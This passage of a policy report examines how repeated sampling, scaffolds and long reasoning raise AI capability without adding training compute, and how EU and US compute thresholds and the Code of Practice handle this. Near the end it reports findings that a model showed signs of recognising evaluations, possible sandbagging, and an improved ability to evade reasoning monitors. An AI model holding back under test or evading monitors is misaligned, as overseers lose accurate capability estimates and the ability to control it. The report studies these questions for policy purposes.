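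DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. With a 15.9 per cent chance per attempt on every issue, the model would have solved practically all of them in 250 attempts.

The gap was larger on competitive programming. The success rate of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02 per cent with one attempt to 7.1 per cent with 10,000, whereas the formula with a uniform p predicts about 86 per cent. Eight Pythia models, from an older open-weight family, solved nothing in 10,000 attempts per problem. That doesn't prove that p was 0, since a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem would fail all 10,000 attempts 37 per cent of the time.

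Repeated attempts could also change how models rank. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 per cent for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51. The owner of a stronger model can repeat attempts too. Within a model family, smaller models needed roughly a constant multiple of the larger models' attempts to reach the same coverage, so extra training reduced the number of attempts needed.

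Counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, Llama-3-8B solved more problems than Llama-3-70B with the same inference compute on formal proofs and both mathematics sets, but Llama-3-70B nearly always did better on competitive programming.

### Recognising a correct answer

When a program can check the answers, any gain in coverage means more problems solved, but most questions can't be checked this way. Brown and colleagues tried two common ways of choosing among answers to mathematics problems without the answer key, which were taking the most common answer and using a reward model to score each one. For Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics, coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

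Bay and Yearick explain that voting stops improving because, as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make the wrong result more certain. In data from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems, at least one attempt was correct on 88 per cent of problems, while the accuracy of voting levelled off at 45 per cent after about 64 attempts.

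An imperfect checker also becomes less reliable as correct answers get rarer. If one attempt in 1,000 is right and the checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad answers, a thousand attempts produce about one correct answer and ten wrong ones that pass. Checkers can also reject correct answers. In the programming benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions the benchmark listed as correct.

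Repeated attempts would increase some of the dangers that legislators worry about more than others. An attacker can test a software exploit on a copy of the target. Someone seeking a biological weapon would need laboratory work to test each suggestion, so a hundred candidate answers would help much less.

### One long attempt or several

More recent work compares repeated attempts with a single longer attempt on problems whose solutions a computer can check. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Its scaffold lets a model write a proof, submit it to a checker, summarise what went wrong and continue, so one attempt can contain hundreds of tries in which the model can draw on earlier failures.

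Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On five of them, single attempts succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time at an average cost of $138. Groups of three shorter attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. Every system in the comparison had solved each of the five problems at least once, so the figures leave out problems where an attempt's chance of success might be 0.

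On a sixth problem, number 125, all 16 attempts ended when Lean ran out of time. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate proof system built on the same model, solved it. All 16 attempts failed in the same way, at least partly because of the software around the model, and a seventeenth with the same setup would probably have failed too.

### Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a harder test with a published budget. Thomas Bloom, who runs an online catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 that he considered especially important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, with a limit of $300 of computation or 72 hours, whichever came first.

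A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups. Counting every attempt, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
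|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI puts the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, a figure that seems to count each failed attempt at its $300 limit. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the software had tracked spending at the prices of an older, cheaper model, so Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. At those prices, the run cost at least $36,000. They corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less, which excluded a $405 solution to problem 1.

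The extra attempts are often a poor example of repeated sampling. Astra never solved problems 1, 548 or 571 for less than $300, so these gains depended on larger budgets as well as more attempts. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so repetition added nothing there. Repetition probably mattered for problems 548 and 571. If each attempt had a one in three chance of success, a single attempt would usually fail, but five attempts would produce a solution 87 per cent of the time. However, three attempts are too few to estimate that chance well, especially when their budgets and setups differed.

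Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none. Its average success rate on them could still be as high as about 1.7 per cent per attempt, close to the 2 per cent in the first example. A hundred attempts at each problem might solve many of them or none, and would cost at least $1.7 million at $300 an attempt.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Astra had not solved 12 of the 17 in Epoch AI's September results, so its failures there don't show that the problems were out of reach for AI.

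### What the zeros show about weaker models

The other four models had one attempt at each problem. On problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time, all eight of their attempts failed. This is good evidence that Astra was much stronger on these two problems, but it doesn't show that the other models had no chance of solving them. A model with a 2 per cent chance on each of the 68 problems would score zero about a quarter of the time with one attempt each, and would solve about 59 with 100 attempts each. A model's chances are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but one attempt per problem isn't enough to distinguish this case from a true zero.

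The zeros also depend on the requirement for a Lean proof. A model can find a correct argument and still run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI notes that an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Weaker models do much better on easier open problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested three models on 492 conjectures about number sequences, with one run per conjecture and a $50 limit. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22 per cent, GPT-5.5 26 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 30 per cent. The share solved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending within a run. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 problems, but it proved a weaker version of one of them, number 138, in the scaffold that Moalla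 and colleagues built.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said the public Claude Fable had reproduced, within 24 hours and without internet access, about half of ten other Astra results that OpenAI announced in August. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and the claim still needs a like-for-like public test.

### Why no compute count registers it

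Repeated attempts, like longer reasoning, don't add to the EU's or the American states' compute counts, because each attempt is an ordinary request that leaves the parameters unchanged. If a customer runs the example model 10,000 times on one problem, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning each time, the attempts use about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of the training compute.

A customer needs no special access or skill to make repeated attempts, only a way to check the answers. Brown and colleagues did their main experiments on Llama and DeepSeek models that other organisations had trained and released. Anyone who downloads such a model can do the same on private computers without the developer knowing. A company that sells access can see the requests, but it can't tell from a single request that it is one of a hundred, so repeated attempts are hard to meter.

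## Scaffolds built around a model: the ARC-AGI results

Repeated sampling takes only a short script that sends the same request many times. A scaffold also does work between requests, such as running tools, keeping notes and checking results. In two well-documented cases, both on ARC Prize's benchmarks, scaffolds raised scores by about 20 and 37 percentage points without changing any model's parameters. On everyday programming tasks, switching between two competent scaffolds usually changes scores by about 3 to 6 points.

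### How a scaffold works

A language model takes in text and returns more text. It can't open a file, and it retains nothing between requests. If someone uses a model to fix a bug in a program, the scaffold sends it the bug report and a list of available commands, such as opening a file or running the program's tests. The model returns a command. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, and the model returns the next command. This continues until the model returns a message that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

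On a long job, the text eventually exceeds the model's context window, the amount it can read at once. The scaffold can delete the oldest part, or have the model write a summary and continue from that, which developers call compaction. It can also let the model save notes and reread them later. These choices account for the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

A scaffold can also check the model's work, by rejecting a fix until the tests pass or by having a second copy of the model review it. The scaffold can run several copies at once, on different parts of the job or on separate attempts at the whole job.

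None of this is training, because the scaffold changes the text that the model reads and leaves the model itself unchanged. Developers do sometimes fine-tune a model to use particular tools, and the laws count that compute, but the amount is small. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that teaching a model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools took about 0.1 per cent of its pretraining compute.

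### Johan Land's system on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the grid puzzles on which OpenAI tested its o3 preview. Solvers get two guesses at each answer. Johan Land, an independent researcher, spent several months in 2025 building a scaffold that calls models from three companies. ARC Prize ran it on 120 unpublished puzzles and announced the result on 3 February 2026. The scaffold scored 72.9 per cent at $38.99 per puzzle, the highest verified score at the time.

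*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that collects up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle, 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some requests present the grids as text, some present them as a picture, and others ask for a program that turns each input grid into its output. The formats vary because an approach that fails in one may succeed in another. If the early answers agree, the system skips the rest to save money.

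Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates, including their reasoning, in one long prompt and chooses the two answers it rates most likely to be right. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the two answers with the most points become the system's guesses. Land designed the judging to pick out correct answers that most candidates had missed. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another wrong grid and only one was correct. The judges identified a single ambiguous detail behind the disagreement and used one guess for each interpretation.

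Land's comparison with other systems on the same puzzles included these:

| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro inside Poetiq's scaffold | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land describes the 54.0 per cent as the score of Gemini 3 Pro alone, but his table credits it to Poetiq, a company that had built a scaffold around the model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmark, also attributes the result to Poetiq's method of repeatedly revising programs. The best baseline is GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort, because it was the strongest model Land used and he ran it at that setting. His system scored 20 points higher than this baseline at about 20 times the cost.

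Most of the gain probably came from making many varied attempts rather than from the judging. Land analysed a separate run on the 120 public puzzles, which contain 167 test grids. The system got 128 grids right. Submitting the two most common answers would have got 120 grids right, so the judges added eight correct grids, including one where they combined parts of several wrong answers. At least one candidate was correct on 144 grids, so better judging could have raised the score further.

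Nobody knows how much of the gain came from using three companies' models instead of one. Land didn't rerun the system with any model removed, because a full run cost about $2,400. Each of his headline scores comes from a single run, so chance may have affected them slightly. The verified score may be too low, because OpenAI's privacy setting for unpublished puzzles turned off tool calls, so the models couldn't test and correct their programs. On the public puzzles, where the models could do this, the system scored 76.1 per cent at $19.69 per puzzle.

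### How long the lead lasted

Nine days after ARC Prize announced Land's result, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had a reported score of 84.6 per cent. In Land's comparison, an earlier preview of Deep Think had scored 45.1 per cent at $77.16 per puzzle. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Land had expected this. He wrote that scores can nearly double from one model generation to the next and that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. He thinks his method would also improve stronger models, but by less.

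The scaffold was ahead for longer than those nine days, because Land had submitted it on 15 December, about two months before Deep Think's score. During that time, someone willing to pay 20 times as much could get better results on these puzzles than any single model on the leaderboard. Even a short lead matters for a law aimed at catastrophic harm, because a scaffold could make a dangerous ability available before developers and regulators expect it.

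Developers can also build successful scaffolds into their models. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting. Outside researchers first applied it to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its reasoning model o1. The laws count the compute a developer uses to train a technique into the parameters, although this may be small. They don't count the compute used to run the same technique on the developer's own servers when answering a request, and customers may not know the developer is using it.

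### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player must work out the goal and the rules by trial and error. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with a person. If a person needs 10 actions and the system takes 100, it earns 1 per cent for that level. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent.

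ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September on 55 unpublished games, using two scaffolds and six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each full run. The table rounds the costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
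|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two scaffolds differ mainly in what the model can remember. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. After each action, the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to carry the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it compacts the conversation when it gets too long. Neither scaffold includes strategies for the games.

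The widely reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings. With both at max effort, the adapter scored 36 points higher than the Standard harness, and at high effort it scored 45 points higher. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at max effort. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with reasoning turned off. One possible reason is that with reasoning turned off, everything the model works out goes into its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize ran each combination only once, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

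The higher scores also cost less at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts improve results by using more inference compute, but the adapter improved them while using less. A law that counted tokens per task would have ranked the more capable setup below the less capable one.

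### What ARC Prize and OpenAI made of the gap

OpenAI had complained about the test two months earlier, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The company explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The software also deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI ran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on them rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

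ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. By September it had decided to publish both kinds of result, labelled separately, because the Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize expects a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) to succeed on the Standard harness. It called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

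OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its technical point is sound. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well Astra performs without a feature its users normally have. The adapter result is a more accurate measure of what the public can do with Astra, and any capability test written into law would have to specify which setup to use.

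The scores also roughly show how much the model contributed. In the Standard harness, Astra beat Sol by 55 points. Astra scored 62.7 per cent without retained reasoning, while Sol scored 38.3 per cent with it, although those two runs used different games. Press reports that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent combined the effects of a better model and a better scaffold.

### Scaffolds designed for particular games

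In earlier tests, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with a scaffold from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0 per cent with and without the scaffold. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with such scaffolds mostly measure the human ingenuity behind them, and left them off its official leaderboard.

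This conclusion is reasonable for a test of general intelligence, but less reassuring for a law about dangerous capabilities, because a malicious user's scaffold has to work on only one task. With a scaffold that suited one game, the same model went from complete failure to near-perfect play on that game, and no average over many games would have predicted that.

Strong models can also build much of the scaffold themselves. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, added the combat rules, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize regards the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but Astra wrote these tools itself.

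### Programming tasks and smaller models

Tools help on practical work too. Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team report that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without them. The model is the same in both cases, so the improvement adds nothing to its training compute. They give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, as another example and warn that the gap between a bare model and a well-designed system may widen as system design improves.

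A fair test on smaller models is harder to arrange because a model without a scaffold can't edit files or run tests. *Beyond the Model* (2026) therefore compared a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with a fuller one, OpenCode. It used models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, both known for open-weight releases. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, the gap between the scaffolds shrank from 6 points to 2.67 as the Qwen models became more capable.

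The pattern was different on GitTaskBench, another set of programming tasks. The weaker models couldn't make good use of the fuller scaffold, and the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max in one family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other. The study attributes the difference to the type and difficulty of the tasks. GitTaskBench had only 54 tasks, so one task changes a score by nearly 2 points. Even so, a more elaborate scaffold doesn't reliably help a weak model catch up, and on unfamiliar work the model may need to be fairly capable before the scaffold helps.

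These results don't contradict Epoch AI's warning. Tools let a model do things it otherwise couldn't, whereas replacing a simple scaffold with a complicated one often adds little. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that a scaffold's complexity doesn't predict how well it works. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 77.6 per cent of a set of software problems in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and 80.9 per cent in Anthropic's own tests. The survey attributes gaps of this size to choices about the scaffold, including its prompts and its method of selecting answers.

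A developer's own product isn't always the best scaffold for its model. In *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a deliberately simple assistant using Claude Opus 4.6 completed 62.2 per cent of attempts at a set of command-line tasks, compared with about 58 per cent for Claude Code with the same model. The 4-point difference on 89 tasks could be due to chance, but the result suggests that outsiders can at least match the developer.

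Simple scaffolds also did well in a 2026 contest for open-source ARC-AGI-3 systems, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). The winner, Tufa Labs, ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on local hardware and let it write and run Python code. The team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance, and credited the gains to better base models and to letting the model see images of the game. The third-place system could use an optional component to choose between several proposed actions, but its best run had all optional components turned off.

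### Expressing the gain as training compute

Regulators would find these gains easier to handle if they could convert them into FLOP. Davidson and colleagues tried to do this in 2023 with a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C, measure its score with an added technique, and estimate C′, the training compute that the same kind of model would need to reach that score without the technique. The gain is C′/C.

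The study's example of an agent scaffold is LATS, which searches through possible steps like a chess program considering moves. On a set of programming exercises, LATS considered five options at each of up to eight steps and called the model twice for each option, or up to 80 times in all. GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. The study put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. By that estimate, the example model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would perform these exercises like one trained with over 9 × 10^25.

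The gains are measured in training compute, as Heim and Koessler reported and Hooker did not. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute and many were worth more than a 20-fold increase, so the upper figure of 20 that both papers cite isn't a limit. They also thought their figures might be too high, because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best.

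The measure works worst for scaffolds. A model without tools can't browse the web or run code however much compute went into training it, so there is no C′ to find. On ARC-AGI-3, the four models that ARC Prize listed at launch all scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, which shows no trend for estimating how much more training would equal a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing different scaffolds on the same tasks instead. The 2026 studies do this, but their results are in percentage points, which can't be counted towards a FLOP threshold.

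### Who counts as the maker

Land did no training, so neither the EU's one-third rule nor California's SB 53 would give him a model developer's duties. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic remain the developers of the models he called. If he sold the system in the EU, he would have only the duties of an AI system's provider. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model inside his scaffold as "combined with other software" and left most of the duties with the model's developer.

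A scaffold can also combine models that are each below the EU's threshold, even though their total training compute exceeds it. If Land had combined three models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, the total would have been 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines add up the compute of earlier models when a developer merges their parameters, but a scaffold passes only text between models. The Commission could try to designate one of the models, but it would have to attribute to that model an ability that came from all three. In Land's real system, GPT-5.2 would be the obvious choice, since it produced most of the candidates and did all the judging.

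Responsibility is much clearer for Astra. OpenAI made the model, the retained reasoning and the compaction, and it offers all three to customers. ARC Prize's adapter only turned the last two on. OpenAI could hardly argue that the 99.9 per cent score was someone else's work, even though the training compute was the same in both tests.

The tools Astra wrote for itself would also weaken the objection that a developer isn't responsible for a scaffold someone else built. An ordinary user may only have to provide a place to run code, and the model builds the rest.

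## The EU Code of Practice: testing with tools and long reasoning once a model is covered

A regulator can account for gains from scaffolds and long reasoning by leaving the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and requiring developers of models above it to test them with good tools and large token budgets. The EU already does much of this through its Code of Practice. The approach suits a covered model whose uses the developer can foresee, but it misses a model trained just under the threshold, which nobody has to test.

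### Who follows the Code

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out how. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek aren't on the list.

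The chapter applies to models rather than AI systems, but under one of its recitals, providers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software others may build around a model and "the computing resources available at inference time". Inference compute is therefore relevant to providers' duties even though it doesn't count towards the training-compute trigger.

### What testers have to do

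Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires testers to use state-of-the-art techniques for elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. Examples include adjusting the token budget, scaffold and tools, fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts. Testers must also limit the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.

The appendix requires testers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model and to match the model's expected use, including the scaffold and tools. Expected use covers products the developer is planning or considering. It also covers products that others have built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out the same use of its own model.

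Under the second standard, OpenAI couldn't rely on ARC Prize's Standard harness to test GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning that this harness discards.

The Code doesn't specify a token budget, and developers write the misuse scenarios themselves. The closest it comes to a figure is in its rules on protecting models from theft, which describe an attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A million dollars would buy 25 billion output tokens, or 250 runs of 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried. The cost of input tokens would reduce the number of runs, but a test with 1 million tokens per task would still use far fewer tokens than such an attacker could afford.

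Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, and testers must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They should also have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers who can fix bugs that lower its scores. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, with adequate access and resources, unless the developer can't find any or the model is no riskier than one that has already passed.

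Developers report their elicitation methods to the AI Office, along with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The public is entitled to at most a summary, which doesn't have to include token budgets.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' practice with the Code's Appendix 3.2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some weapons tests, "pass@5" results, which give the chance of at least one success in five attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a pass@5 of about 10 per cent, but a user who made 100 attempts would have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

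### When testing has to be repeated

| What happens | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| The model reaches a point the developer set in advance, which can be an amount of inference compute | Run lighter tests |
| The developer plans to add tools or raise token limits, in a way that undermines its case that the risk is acceptable | Complete a new assessment before making the change available |
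| Other people's use of the model changes enough to undermine that case | Complete a new assessment within a reasonable time after finding out |
| Better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong | The same |
| Six months pass | Update the report, if the model is among the developer's most capable and has changed, unless a stronger one is about to replace it |

The Code calls the preset points "trigger points", but they only determine when a developer tests a model that the law already covers.

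The Code doesn't specify who must make a change for it to count, so a scaffold built by someone other than the developer could require a new assessment. Developers must also monitor their models after release. The Code suggests watching software repositories, public forums and leaderboards, where new scaffolds usually appear.

### GPT-6.2 as an example

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released in November with GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, shows how this works in practice. OpenAI concluded that both models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own framework.

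In one of OpenAI's tests, the models tried to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5 per cent and the older GPT-6 Astra in 31.5 per cent. With three attempts at each flaw, GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least once on at most about 90 per cent of the flaws.

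An outside firm, Irregular, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. However, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

Finding a new flaw is a more worrying ability than exploiting a published one, so the outside test added important evidence. But the two tests used different tasks, so they don't show whether Irregular was better at eliciting the model's abilities. To compare them, both teams would have to run the same tasks with their own scaffolds and report their token budgets, which the Code doesn't require.

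Outside testing sometimes supports the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development due to AI, and outside testing was consistent with that. The evidence was less clear two months later, when thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* contrasted Anthropic's similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2 with an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR estimated that development inside Anthropic had sped up by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The two findings don't contradict each other, because METR's estimate was for a different internal model, but 1.9 is only just below the threshold of 2.

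A larger budget doesn't help if a model recognises the test and holds back. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. Scores on some biological tests fell slightly, and thezvi worries that sandbagging might be part of the reason, though there are other possible explanations.

### Three gaps and three proposed reforms

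Caparelli Piochi's ICML poster proposes making requirements of this kind more specific. It identifies three gaps and pairs each with a reform.

| Gap | Reform | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained below the threshold can match leading models by using more inference compute | Developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one request | Signed technical specifications and logs |
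| Tests at a fixed token budget don't show what a model can do with a larger one | Developers run dangerous-capability tests at the largest budget they offer | A benchmark run at several budgets |
| Companies hide a model's reasoning, and visible reasoning may not show how it reached its answer | Companies log full reasoning in high-risk uses and let auditors see it | Developers disclose training methods that make written reasoning less reliable |

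The second reform would add the most to the Code, which requires testers to adapt the token budget but doesn't specify by how much. Testing at several budgets would also let them roughly forecast performance beyond the largest one. This would help on the long tasks where AISI found no plateau, because no single budget can show a model's full ability on them.

One weakness of the first reform is that a limit on each request doesn't cap the total tokens used by a scaffold that makes hundreds of requests. At 20,000 tokens per request, 500 requests use 10 million tokens. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents work this way. A declared budget for a whole task would describe them better. The developer could set that budget for its own products, but could only guess it for a customer's scaffold.

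The poster also warns that an agent's combined inference compute can far exceed the model's training compute, but that is true only of a popular model's total use, not of one person's task.

Logs would help investigators after an incident, but only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Caparelli Piochi calls this an open research problem. In some tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes the problem more urgent.

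For open-weight models, the poster proposes replacing the declared budget with a disclosure in the model's documentation. A user running the model privately could ignore that disclosure.

The three reforms are duties that don't change which models the law covers. Caparelli Piochi suggests adding them to the Code as technical annexes and having national AI safety institutes use them in their tests. But a company whose model stays below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to follow the Code, so declaring a budget wouldn't close the first gap. An institute could choose to test such a model, but it would first have to suspect that the model was dangerous.

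### Scaffolds that a developer can and can't foresee

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it. A month later, someone else publishes a scaffold that helps the model find software flaws. If similar scaffolds already existed for other models, the developer's testers should have used an equivalent before release. If the scaffold is new, the developer should discover it through monitoring and test the model again, and could then tighten its safeguards or restrict access. In this case the duties work better than changing the trigger would, because they respond to what the model can do.

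A developer can't foresee every scaffold. OpenAI could have predicted that customers would make many attempts with GPT-5.2 and choose among the answers, but probably not Johan Land's design. Criminals also have no reason to publish their scaffolds, so monitoring may miss the most dangerous ones.

The Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for testers who failed to get the best from the model and for improvements after the assessment. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and the evidence doesn't support a single figure, because the gains from changing a scaffold differ so much from one test to another.

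One exemption could also leave capability gains undetected. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The developer shows this partly with lightweight benchmarks. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so two models could score the same on a lightweight benchmark and differ considerably with a large token budget. The Code requires developers to consider other known differences, but they may not know about this one without running the longer tests.

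A new assessment is also less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies already in circulation.

### How tests go out of date

Better scaffolds and larger token budgets can make a published test result out of date. The tests also become outdated. OpenAI probably used recent Chrome flaws because models may have learned about older ones in training. It made the comparison fair by running the same test on GPT-6 Astra, but it will need newer flaws to test future models.

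Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The Code requires a new assessment when better methods undermine the old one, but someone has to develop those methods first. Until then, a six-month update that relies on an outdated test may find nothing new.

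### A model that never reaches the threshold

The example model, with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, is not covered by these requirements, so its developer has no duty to test it with a scaffold, monitor what others build or tell the AI Office when its abilities grow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider without a systemic-risk model can choose to sign the safety chapter. However, the providers most likely to cause concern are the least likely to sign voluntarily.

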